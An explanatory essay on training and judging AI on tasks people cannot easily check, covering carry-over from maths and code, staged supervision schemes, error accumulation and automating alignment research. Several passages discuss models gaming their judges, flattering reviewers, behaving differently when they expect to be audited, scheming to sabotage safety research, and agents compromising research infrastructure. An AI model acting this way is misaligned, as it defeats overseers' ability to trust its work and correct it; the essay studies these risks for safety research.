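Even the honest methods depended on the answer key. The student trained without correct labels, but the agents used scores based on those labels to decide which ideas to keep. Nobody could give them such scores on a hard-to-supervise task, so they would have to develop a method on tasks with known answers and trust it elsewhere. The mixed results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore better evidence of how useful the method is than the 0.97.

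### From maths and code to other skills

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects carry-over on a much larger scale. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compares reinforcement learning today with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and picked up skills nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a pattern of house sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is likewise coming to generalise more widely as it expands from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

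He says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He is almost certain that this will continue, but has some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord disputes this and thinks that skills that are harder to check follow a lower curve. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes a middle position, that a model needs checkable tasks to train on but what it learns often works on other tasks too, though less well.

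#### A controlled comparison

Commercial models can't settle this question because their developers train them on both kinds of reward. To separate the two, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Where and What to Reward?*) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same algorithm for every copy and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. An AI judge then scored the models on two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

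| Training | Competition maths (MATH-500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, marked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, marked against reference answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training improved the model's replies to open-ended requests, producing about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. The gap between the two kinds of training remained after Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, and a second AI judge ranked the models in the same order.

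Broadening the checkable training from maths to many subjects raised the AlpacaEval score by only about five points, and a similar model trained on 46 times as many of the many-subject questions scored only 30.3. These results are weak evidence against Amodei's expectation, because the models were small, the training took a few hours, and every question asked for a single short answer. Amodei has in mind much larger models and a much wider range of tasks.

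Carry-over also worked in the other direction. The model trained on chat improved at maths almost as much as the one trained on maths, although its reward model was never given a correct answer. Both kinds of training probably brought out abilities the model already had, which makes the carry-over less surprising and gives less reason to expect it on tasks where the model lacks the ability.

*DeepSeek-R1* is a reminder that even this much isn't guaranteed, since a round of training aimed at reasoning lowered the model's ArenaHard score.

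#### Advice about research

Evidence on research judgement is harder to find. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%.

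In every case the person had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The newer model seems to give better advice, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that came from training on checkable tasks, from feedback on research or from a larger model. The problems were also ones such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, where researchers can soon see whether a step has worked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

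#### Which curve is rising?

Bowkis and colleagues respond to Amodei's argument. They accept that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but say this is weak evidence of carry-over. People can judge writing well enough to train models on it, so the improvement probably came from training on human feedback or the model's own critiques of similar work. Yin and colleagues' results support only part of this explanation, because chat scores rose most when the training rewarded good chat but also rose without any such reward.

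A more basic problem with the argument over curves is that companies rely on judges to measure the less checkable skills. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but a Claude model decided what counted as success. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that models are getting better at making work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it. If he is right, the measured curve for less checkable skills could match the one for checkable skills even though the true curve is lower. Anthropic could then be right about apparent quality and Ord about true quality.

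### Training proxies

Instead of relying on carry-over from maths or code in general, a developer can pair the task they care about with a related task that is easier to train on. Bowkis and colleagues call the first the true task and the second the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

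There is good reason to hope that training a model to predict how models will behave in many different tests would also make it better at designing tests. It may have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest to predict their behavior, and that knowledge would help with both tasks.

A model trained to predict test results may learn only patterns specific to those tests. Suppose the existing tests are all short conversations in which the model being tested gains nothing by lying. The first model could learn to predict their results almost perfectly from the wording of the questions, without learning how models behave when a lie would help them. It might then design another test of the same kind, and its record of accurate predictions would make that test look trustworthy.

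To find out which of these happened, someone has to judge the experiments that the model designs. The developer used a training proxy because nobody could judge such experiments reliably, so the developer can't confirm that the skill carried over.

A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a model's skill has carried over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has. Reviewers would approve 80% of the model's designs if the skill carried over, and 70% if it didn't, because the designs would still look professional. One approval then raises the developer's estimate only from 50% to about 53%. A long run of approvals would raise it further, but only if the developer knew both approval rates, and estimating the 70% rate requires recognising the bad designs.

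Even if a skill carries over to tasks people cannot check during training, it might not carry over to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can reduce the difference between training and real use by continuing to train on data from real use. But that training also needs a reward.

### Predicting carry-over without checking it

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out of the circle. One is for developers to understand generalisation well enough to predict whether a skill will carry over, without having to check. Engineers use theory this way when they calculate how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried.

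No such theory exists for language models, and the evidence so far suggests that simple rules won't be enough. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess puzzles, so extrapolating from the language tasks would have predicted the wrong direction for chess. They also list as an open question whether anyone can estimate a model's errors on new tasks without labels.

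A limited theory might still be useful if it identified the conditions a method needs. Wen and colleagues' two failures show that developers could check only some of these conditions without an answer key. On Claude Sonnet 4, the method failed because the model's preferences between replies were too weak. Developers can measure the strength of a preference without knowing which reply is better, so a check before training could have predicted that failure. On code, the method failed because the student's initial judgments were often wrong, which the researchers could establish only with the answer key.

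Researchers could test a more ambitious theory by using it to predict PGRs on many tasks before anyone looks at the answers. If its predictions kept succeeding, including on tasks unlike those that inspired it, researchers would have good reason to trust it. But all those tasks would have answer keys, so applying the theory to a task without one would still mean extrapolating from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying what happens inside models as they learn, which could provide evidence beyond scores.

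### Checking carry-over with better judgement

The other option is to get better at judging the true task, for example through scalable oversight. This can help even when a developer cannot afford enough judgements to train on the true task directly, because checking a model takes far fewer judgements than training one. Training directly on Ye and Benton's stand-in expert took on the order of 100,000 gradings, but a sample of 400 is enough to measure a success rate to within about five percentage points. A panel of experts who spend a week on each experiment, or a debate followed by a test of the point that decided it, might be affordable for a few hundred cases but far too expensive for training.

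A judge who only checks the finished model is also harder to exploit, because the model never trains on that judge's verdicts. This advantage disappears if developers use the check too often. Suppose they try 20 training proxies and keep the one whose model the panel likes best. The panel's verdict then becomes a proxy reward, as in best-of-n sampling, and the chosen model may be the one that best exploits the panel's mistakes. Wen and colleagues' agents did much the same when they kept submitting predictions and selected the lucky ones. Developers would need to reserve a second panel, or a set of unused cases, for the final choice.

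None of this helps if the panel confidently makes the same mistake as everyone else. The results of finished research that a model has never seen could be used to correct the panel. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using these results to compare training proxies.

Researchers would have to wait longer to check the pension forecast. To test whether skill at one-year forecasts carries over to ten-year ones, they need reforms that are at least ten years old and a model whose training text doesn't cover the reforms' effects. They could train a model only on text from before the reforms, but it would have far less knowledge than the models people now want forecasts from, so the result might not hold for a stronger model.

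## Can training move in stages from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot?

In staged training, a developer trains a model on tasks that people can judge reliably, uses that model to help judge slightly harder tasks, trains the next model on those judgements, and repeats the process until reaching tasks that nobody can judge unaided. Each step is smaller than the single jump from training a model on one-year forecasts to asking it for ten-year forecasts.

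The order of the stages matters because each one prepares the supervision for the next. Some curricula only change what the model learns first, for example by adding rubric criteria one at a time or by starting with the labels that a weak teacher is sure of, and do not improve the judge.

### Building hard answers from easy ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person receives a question that is too hard for them, splits it into smaller questions, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to produce that answer directly. As long as a person with several copies does a little better than one copy alone, the model always has slightly better answers to learn from.

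At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone, and the model learns to answer those. The person can then hand simple questions to the model and manage slightly harder ones, which the model learns in turn. Nobody has to decide when one stage ends and the next begins. If each question splits into five and the splitting goes four levels deep, the model is learning to reproduce the work of a team that answers 625 small questions.

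For the pension forecast, the person might ask how many people would retire later, how employers would respond and what would happen to tax revenue. Each question splits into smaller ones until they can be answered from a table of statistics. Nobody grades the forecast as a whole. The training signal is the answer the person reaches by combining the parts, so what counts as a good forecast depends on how they combine them.

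Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. If a model can follow an item through 32 shuffles, asking it twice gives the answer for 64. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from the true answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine their answers, while training on the true answers required tens of millions of them.

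So the method can work when the splitting is perfect. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether people can split real questions. OpenAI later tried a related approach with real people, who judged a model's summaries of short passages so that it could build up a summary of a whole book. The book summaries were only moderately good. One likely reason is that what matters in a passage often depends on what happens much later in the book.

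### Training the judge's assistants first

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to judging. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set it out as a research direction. It works roughly like this:

1. Train models with ordinary human feedback on tasks that people can judge.
2. Choose tasks of this kind that help with evaluation, such as checking a proof.
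3. Let people use these assistants to judge a harder task, and train a reward model on the assisted judgements.
4. Train a model on the harder task with that reward model, then use it as an assistant for something harder still.

Leike (2019) gave an example that resembles the review of a research paper. One assistant reports whether the paper is well written, and others report whether it is novel and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. A person who could not check the proofs can still combine the reports into a verdict. The next stage can begin once the assistants it needs are reliable. The final reward still comes from a person's judgement, through a reward model.

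The method works only if evaluating a task's output is easier than doing the task. *New safety research agenda*, a forum post about the proposal, states this condition and describes the method as a form of iterated amplification. If judging whether a paper is novel is as hard as writing one, the helper task is no easier to supervise than the original, and the sequence never reaches a task that a person can judge.

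OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research followed a similar sequence. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate difficult work, and finally train models to do alignment research. People would judge that research with AI assistance. The plan assumed that judging the research would be easier than doing it.

### Grading how a model investigates

Both methods assume that someone can recognise a good answer once it is broken into small enough parts. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) instead proposes grading how a model reaches its answers, which he calls training for truth-seeking.

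Developers first give the model research questions and score how it updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. For example, Clymer would ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. The developers train several models under slightly different conditions to reduce the influence of any one grader. When a question matters and nobody can judge the answer, these models research and debate it for the equivalent of many months of human work, and the developers follow their joint advice.

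The last step involves no reward. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who can nudge a moving stone in the right direction by brushing the ice in front of it, but don't carry it to the target. He wants the model to end up with better beliefs than its graders, even if it starts with poor ones.

Before the hand-over, developers would test the models on held-out material to decide whether the stage is over. They might train the models only on text from before 2020, then check whether the models forecast later events better than people do and, as in the earlier test on finished research, discover the main results of later research.

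In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues outlined a version of the plan, drawing on Clymer, Leike and others, in order to criticise it. The plan starts with Agent 0, an AI agent that people have confirmed is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Agent 0 helps gather evidence about whether its successor, Agent 1, is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2. Each step is supposed to be small enough for the current agent to handle. People do most of the difficult judging at the start, but later they act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

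### A critic that practises on checkable tasks

Nobody has carried out any of these plans in full, but developers have built systems that use parts of them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did so in training Kimi K2, an open model it released in July 2025. K2 produced several answers to an open-ended prompt and then compared them in pairs against rubrics. These comparisons supplied the reward.

Moonshot first trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks that a program could mark. Moonshot hoped that as the critic got better at recognising correct solutions in maths and code, it would also get better at judging advice or fiction.

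This should make it harder for the critic to drift towards approving everything, as self-judging models can. But checkable tasks correct only the faults that show up on them. Moonshot acknowledged that its rubrics might favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, because they penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong". Programs that mark code are unlikely to correct this, since they run the code without assessing the tone of the explanation. A reward for sounding certain would teach a model to overstate its confidence in a ten-year forecast.

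K2 did well on open-ended requests, ranking fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July 2025 on a public website where users vote between chatbot replies. That ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed. The two kinds of training also ran side by side, so K2 provides evidence about carry-over from checkable tasks to a judge, but little about whether the order of the stages matters.

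### Proofs that experts stopped grading

DeepSeek went further in replacing people. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof checker can't read. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

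They used these scores to train an AI judge, which had to list a proof's flaws and then score it. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was

1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge could get the full reward this way by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reason. The researchers therefore asked experts to grade the judge's criticisms as well, and trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding the second judge's verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of that rise may be over-optimisation, because the second judge was used both to train the first judge and to measure the improvement.

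#### Paying the writer to admit mistakes

The proof writer started as a copy of the judge. It had to write a proof and then criticise and score its own work, for a reward of

0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q

P is the judge's score for the proof, S is the writer's score for its own proof, and Q is the quality of the writer's self-criticism. When a proof is fundamentally flawed (P = 0), the writer earns 0.24 if it also scores the proof 0 and explains the flaw correctly, and nothing if it scores the proof as perfect. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the judge could easily find the flaws.

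#### Labels without experts

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the judge needed new examples to learn from. Grading them by hand was slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the job:

1. The judge assesses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a flaw, the second judge checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring assessments survive this check, the proof gets that lowest score.
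4. If no assessment finds a real flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

The procedure works because it is easier to confirm a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find one. If the judge has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in each assessment, and the assessments are independent, it will notice the flaw at least once in 16 assessments about 97% of the time. But if the judge cannot detect a certain kind of flaw at all, it will miss it every time, and the proof will enter the training data with a perfect score.

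Experts graded the best proofs that the finished model produced using a great deal of computation. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Because the experts took no part in the training, their marks are good evidence that the automatic labels were not badly wrong.

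DeepSeek automated judgements that experts could have made for every proof if they had had the time. No stage of its training included proofs that people would misjudge.

### The receding-supervision ladder

Yang and colleagues classify training methods by how much people still have to supply while the model is learning. Their ladder has five levels:

| Level | What people still supply | Example |
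|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer or judgement for every training case | People's choices between pairs of replies |
| L1 | Standards, which a reusable judge applies to many cases | A reward model or a rubric |
| L2 | Tasks and environments, while rewards come from outcomes, references or the model itself | Majority votes |
| L3 | Broad goals and limits, while the system also finds or creates its own tasks | A model that sets itself harder problems |
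| L4 | Intentions, safety limits and independent checks | Rewards, tasks and model that develop together |

Ordinary RLHF covers both L0 (the comparisons) and L1 (the reward model). Yang and colleagues discuss Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2 under L1. DeepSeekMath-V2 stays at L1 despite its automatic labels, because the mathematicians' scores and criteria still define a good proof. The later generations in Bowkis and colleagues' sketch, which propose their own research directions and measures of success, would be at L3 or above.

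The ladder describes where supervision comes from, not how reliable it is or how hard the tasks are. An economist who grades every pension forecast works at L0 but may be wrong each time. A chess program that learns from wins and losses is at L2, and its reward is exact. So moving up the ladder is not the same as moving from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't, although staged training would have to do both.

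### How errors pass from stage to stage

A simple model shows what staged training depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let e be the share of judgements that are wrong after one stage. The next stage corrects a share c of the errors it inherits and adds new errors n:

e' = (1 − c)e + n

Suppose each stage adds errors in 2% of judgements and the first stage inherits none.

| After stage | No correction (c = 0) | Half corrected (c = 0.5) | Errors amplified (c = −0.2) |
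|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 4.0% | 51.9% |

When c is positive, the error settles at n/c wherever it starts. In the middle column, n/c is 4%. If the first judges are wrong 10% of the time and c is 0.5, the error falls to 7% after one stage and 5.5% after two, then approaches 4%. If c is zero, the original 10% stays and the new errors add to it, giving 30% after ten stages. Clymer hopes that a model can begin with poor beliefs and end with good ones, which would require c to be well above zero.

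A negative c means that a stage makes inherited errors more common, as over-optimisation against a flawed judge can.

#### Averages hide the errors that last

In practice, some errors are easier to correct than others. Suppose each stage introduces new errors in 2% of judgements. Half are slips, and each later stage corrects 80% of those that remain. The other half are misconceptions that every later stage shares, so they are never corrected. After ten stages, about 1.25% of judgements contain slips and 10% contain misconceptions.

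A developer who measured correction between the first two stages would find that it removed 40% of the errors and predict that the total would settle at 5%. After ten stages, the total is actually more than 11% and still rising. The prediction is too low because early measurements mostly reflect errors that are easy to catch, and the errors that no stage catches keep accumulating.

### Evidence on how much gets corrected

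The performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong experiments gives a rough idea of c. If training on true answers would produce a perfect student, a PGR of 0.5 means that the student makes half as many errors as its teacher, including any new errors the student adds. By this measure, the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments corrected far more of their teachers' errors on language tasks than in predicting which replies people prefer, where most of the errors remained. This weakness matters because a staged plan needs good judges above all.

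Burns and colleagues also tested staging directly. They trained a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, instead of training the largest on the smallest model's labels. This helped on chess puzzles, where a strong model otherwise learned almost nothing from a very weak one. It brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences, the task closest to human judgement.

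DeepSeek's result is more encouraging. Its judge and writer improved each other over several rounds, the last two without new human labels, and the final proofs still satisfied experts. In mathematics, though, one reader can point to an error in a proof and a second can confirm it without trusting the first. A mistaken assumption about how workers respond to pension rules is harder to identify, and the reader may make the same assumption.

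*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that a model's critiques are more reliable as training feedback when developers add safeguards such as filtering out poor critiques, using different critic models and checking against outside evidence where it exists. Filtering and using different critics can remove occasional errors and the blind spots of a single model, but only outside evidence can remove a mistake that all the models and their developers share.

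Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a low c in staged plans. Successive agents are likely to share training data and methods, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that reach the next stage have been selected for being hard to catch.

A staged plan could bring in evidence at every stage from sources such as resolved forecasts or new experiments. Without it, each stage can only recombine judgments from earlier stages.

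### Learning to please the judge

Success on judged tasks may mean only that the model has learned what its judge likes. A perfect record in the first stage can't rule this out, because pleasing the judge differs from doing the task correctly only in later stages, when the judge starts to make mistakes.

A longer first stage could even make this worse if reward-seeking grows during training, though the evidence that it does is mixed. DeepSeek faced a version of the problem within its first stage, when its judge could report flaws that did not exist. The researchers could correct this because experts could read the criticisms and say which flaws were real.

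Developers can check whether a model gives true answers or just the answers the judge prefers by testing it on questions where they know the answer and know that the judge gets it wrong. A model that answers these correctly, even though it can predict that the judge will mark it down, is probably not just trying to please the judge. But the test can use only judging mistakes that someone has already discovered.

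Clymer proposes choosing questions on which graders have no preconceptions, so that a model gains no reward by agreeing with them. This removes one kind of flattery but does little against invented evidence, which misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiments even though they had no stake in the answers.

A commenter on Clymer's post makes a related objection to grading the process. Training a model to look as if it updates its beliefs carefully produces work that looks careful, and ranking such work by how careful it really is takes time and expertise. The critics use "slop" to mean flawed work that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer replies that models should learn to find subtle mistakes because the training rewards them for it, as long as people can identify the subtle mistakes the models make. People can't do this on hard-to-supervise tasks.

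### Telling judged work from unjudged work

A model might behave well on tasks it expects someone to judge and differently on the rest. Another objection in the comments is that hiding from the model which tasks will be judged would require severely limiting what it knows. A model that has read most of the scientific literature can often tell whether a question already has an accepted answer. If developers remove enough of that knowledge to prevent this, the model may no longer be much use for research.

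Being able to tell the difference is harmful only if the model also has a reason to act on it. A model has such a reason if it learned to earn reward rather than to do the task well, so this objection is most serious if the previous one is right.

Random audits offer a partial defence. Suppose a developer gives the model 1,000 hard tasks and, after it has finished, picks 50 at random for a panel of experts to examine for a month each. Any task could be audited, so the model has an incentive to do all of them well. This works only if a month of expert effort is enough to reach a reliable verdict. On questions that no panel can settle, audits provide no such incentive because they can't expose a bad answer.

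### Deciding when to move on

Every staged plan needs a point at which developers stop relying on people and start relying on the models. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith uses a milestone that Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A developer with such a system could rely on it instead of people without doing worse, and would get the work done much faster.

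Leike has recommended a way to test whether AI assistance is good enough. Researchers take answers to hard questions and plant a subtle flaw in some of them. They then randomly assign judges to work with or without assistance and compare how often each group spots the altered answers. Researchers don't need an answer key for the original questions because they know what they changed. The test can show that assistance helps people find the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant, but not flaws that nobody has thought of.

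Developers can also test the reward before each stage. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system for tool-using AI agents that tests a reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the cases collected so far, and freezes the reward while it is in use. In staged training, this would keep the standard from drifting during a stage and give developers a clear rule for when to start the next one. However, someone has to know the right verdict on each counterexample.

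A strict test needs many cases, even when their answers are reliable. A judge that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 150 independent cases right in a row. To be reasonably confident that a judge's error rate is below 2%, a developer therefore needs to see it get about 150 cases right without a mistake, and needs a fresh set of cases for every stage. The cases would also have to resemble the tasks in the next stage, for which answers are scarcest.

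It is also unclear which method of assisted judgement developers should use at each stage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and rewards for individual reasoning steps for AI agents in real use. Rewards for individual steps have the best results, but mostly in mathematics and code, where people can check a single step. Open-ended work often has no steps that people can check individually.

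### Models that correct themselves

Clymer's answer to these objections requires that the models not be badly misaligned at the start, meaning that they mostly try to do their work earnestly, as most people do. They must also stay that way as their research becomes too complex for people to follow. He suggests that a varied group of models could monitor one another, using lie detectors as well as observing behaviour, and fix or report problems. People would then only need to make sure that this self-correction works in the early stages, while they can still help.

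He argues that if both conditions hold, developers lose nothing by relying on the models. The models might be a little sycophantic or biased, but the human researchers they replace are too.

Critics in the comments reply that any model trained to look well aligned will look that way whether or not it is, so looking aligned is weak evidence for the first condition. They also think Clymer divides models too neatly into earnest ones and schemers. A model might have no settled goals, or goals that depend on its surroundings, such as a desire for status. One critic expects a group of such models to be chaotic, with nothing to steer them back towards what their developers wanted.

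Clymer answers that people have messy goals too, and that human institutions still tend to correct themselves over time. He also thinks AI systems can be more dependable than people, and cites Claude's apparent respect for the law. The critic objects that people have long experience of how other people change, such as when a lawyer gives up his career to become a monk, but very little experience of how AI systems change. A model that acts lawfully today may not keep the same goals after years of independent research.

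The disagreement is largely about c. Models that monitor one another will catch many problems if, as Clymer expects, they go wrong at different times and in different ways. But closely related models trained on similar data may go wrong together, and none of them will report the problem. Training them under slightly different conditions may not be enough to prevent this.

Clymer accepts that his method fails if the models are badly misaligned, for example because they want human approval above all else, and that developers need separate research to rule this out. But neither programs nor people can yet reliably judge whether a model is honest or only appears to be. His plan therefore requires a judgement at the first stage that is as hard as those it leaves until the last stage.

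## What happens when the task is alignment research?

Clymer proposes handing alignment research over to AI systems, and the large laboratories have similar plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated research "intern". The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and this system could also work on safety and alignment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives as a reason for such plans that AI is beginning to build itself and safety research has to keep pace.

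A program can check some alignment research. For example, it can count how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. But no program can determine what those counts imply about a more capable model with real power, and the people who judge this may all make the same mistake.

Mistakes in alignment research can also be unusually harmful. In ordinary AI research, as Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a mistake may ruin a training run, and the researchers try again. If they wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, they may discover the mistake only after deployment and may not get a second try.

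So far, developers have been able to try again after a failure. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and tightened its controls. But later systems may be capable enough to do damage that nobody can undo.

### From test results to a verdict on safety

Bowkis and colleagues set aside two obvious ways for automated alignment research to fail. The agents might sabotage it on purpose, or they might find no way to align the next model, in which case the developers would at least know. They argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce research that convinces everyone and is wrong. The argument goes roughly like this:

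1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate must be calibrated, so that if developers put the risk at 1% for each of 100 agents, about one of them turns out to be scheming.
2. Nobody can safely measure this directly, because that would mean giving an advanced agent the chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave.
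3. Someone has to judge what each result implies about the real agent.
4. Someone has to combine many such judgements into one probability.
5. Human judgement is systematically flawed at both of these tasks, so agents trained on it will repeat the flaws, and reviewers will miss them.
6. In most fields, later results expose such errors. In this one, the later result may be a deployed agent that misbehaves.

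People still do most of the judging in steps 3 and 4, but the agents have to make judgements too. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Later, the agents would also invent the measures of progress, as people invented performance gap recovered (PGR). A flaw in such a measure would affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

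This argument is about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. It would hold even if agents were no worse at research than people, since people make these errors too.

### Why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss.
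- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, models can sometimes recognise from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test written by one model might give itself away to another through details that no reviewer would check.
- Agents that share parameters and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts.
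- The solution for a very advanced system may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

The evidence for the first reason is fairly good, since people in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved more wrong answers after the model was trained this way. This reason applies mainly where developers reward agents for reviewers' approval, and less where a program supplies the reward. The last reason is the most speculative because it concerns systems much more capable than today's.

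### What ten passed tests are worth

Shared mistakes are a problem even when every individual study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test with probability 1/3. If u is the probability that an unsafe model passes all n tests, then after n passes

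P(unsafe) = u / (1 + u)

If the tests are independent, u = (1/3)^n. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every model pass, perhaps because models can tell they are being tested. Then u = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^n.

| Tests passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if tests are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
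| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

The two columns are close after one test, but after ten, a developer who wrongly assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. Further tests of the same kind hardly help, because the risk never falls below about 9%, however many the model passes.

Varying the tests would help much more. If the developer replaces the ten tests with two groups of five, and each group has an independent 10% chance of a shared flaw, the risk after all ten tests pass is about 1.1%. Examining the shared assumption closely enough to cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk by about as much.

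#### Finding the connections

Both remedies require someone to know what the tests have in common. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others don't show up even when researchers compare every pair of papers. For example, if you toss two coins, the first result, the second result, and whether they match look unrelated when you compare them in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

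Separate studies can also suddenly come to share an error. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

Developers could base the assessment on a few key papers to leave fewer connections to work out, but they would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Safety engineers draw networks that record how one piece of evidence depends on another, though these can include only the dependencies someone has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight don't solve the problem either. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

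Cautious developers will probably trust AI-made research less than their own if they know it contains errors they can't find, so their main problem will be wasted research rather than false confidence. But they need to know how much to discount the research. If the chance of a shared flaw is really 50%, ten passes leave a 33% chance that the model is unsafe, but a developer who assumed a 10% chance of a flaw would put the risk at 9%.

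### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge a large part of alignment research well. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what the explanation predicts, and they can run another experiment to check. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, because no result arrives in time to settle the question.

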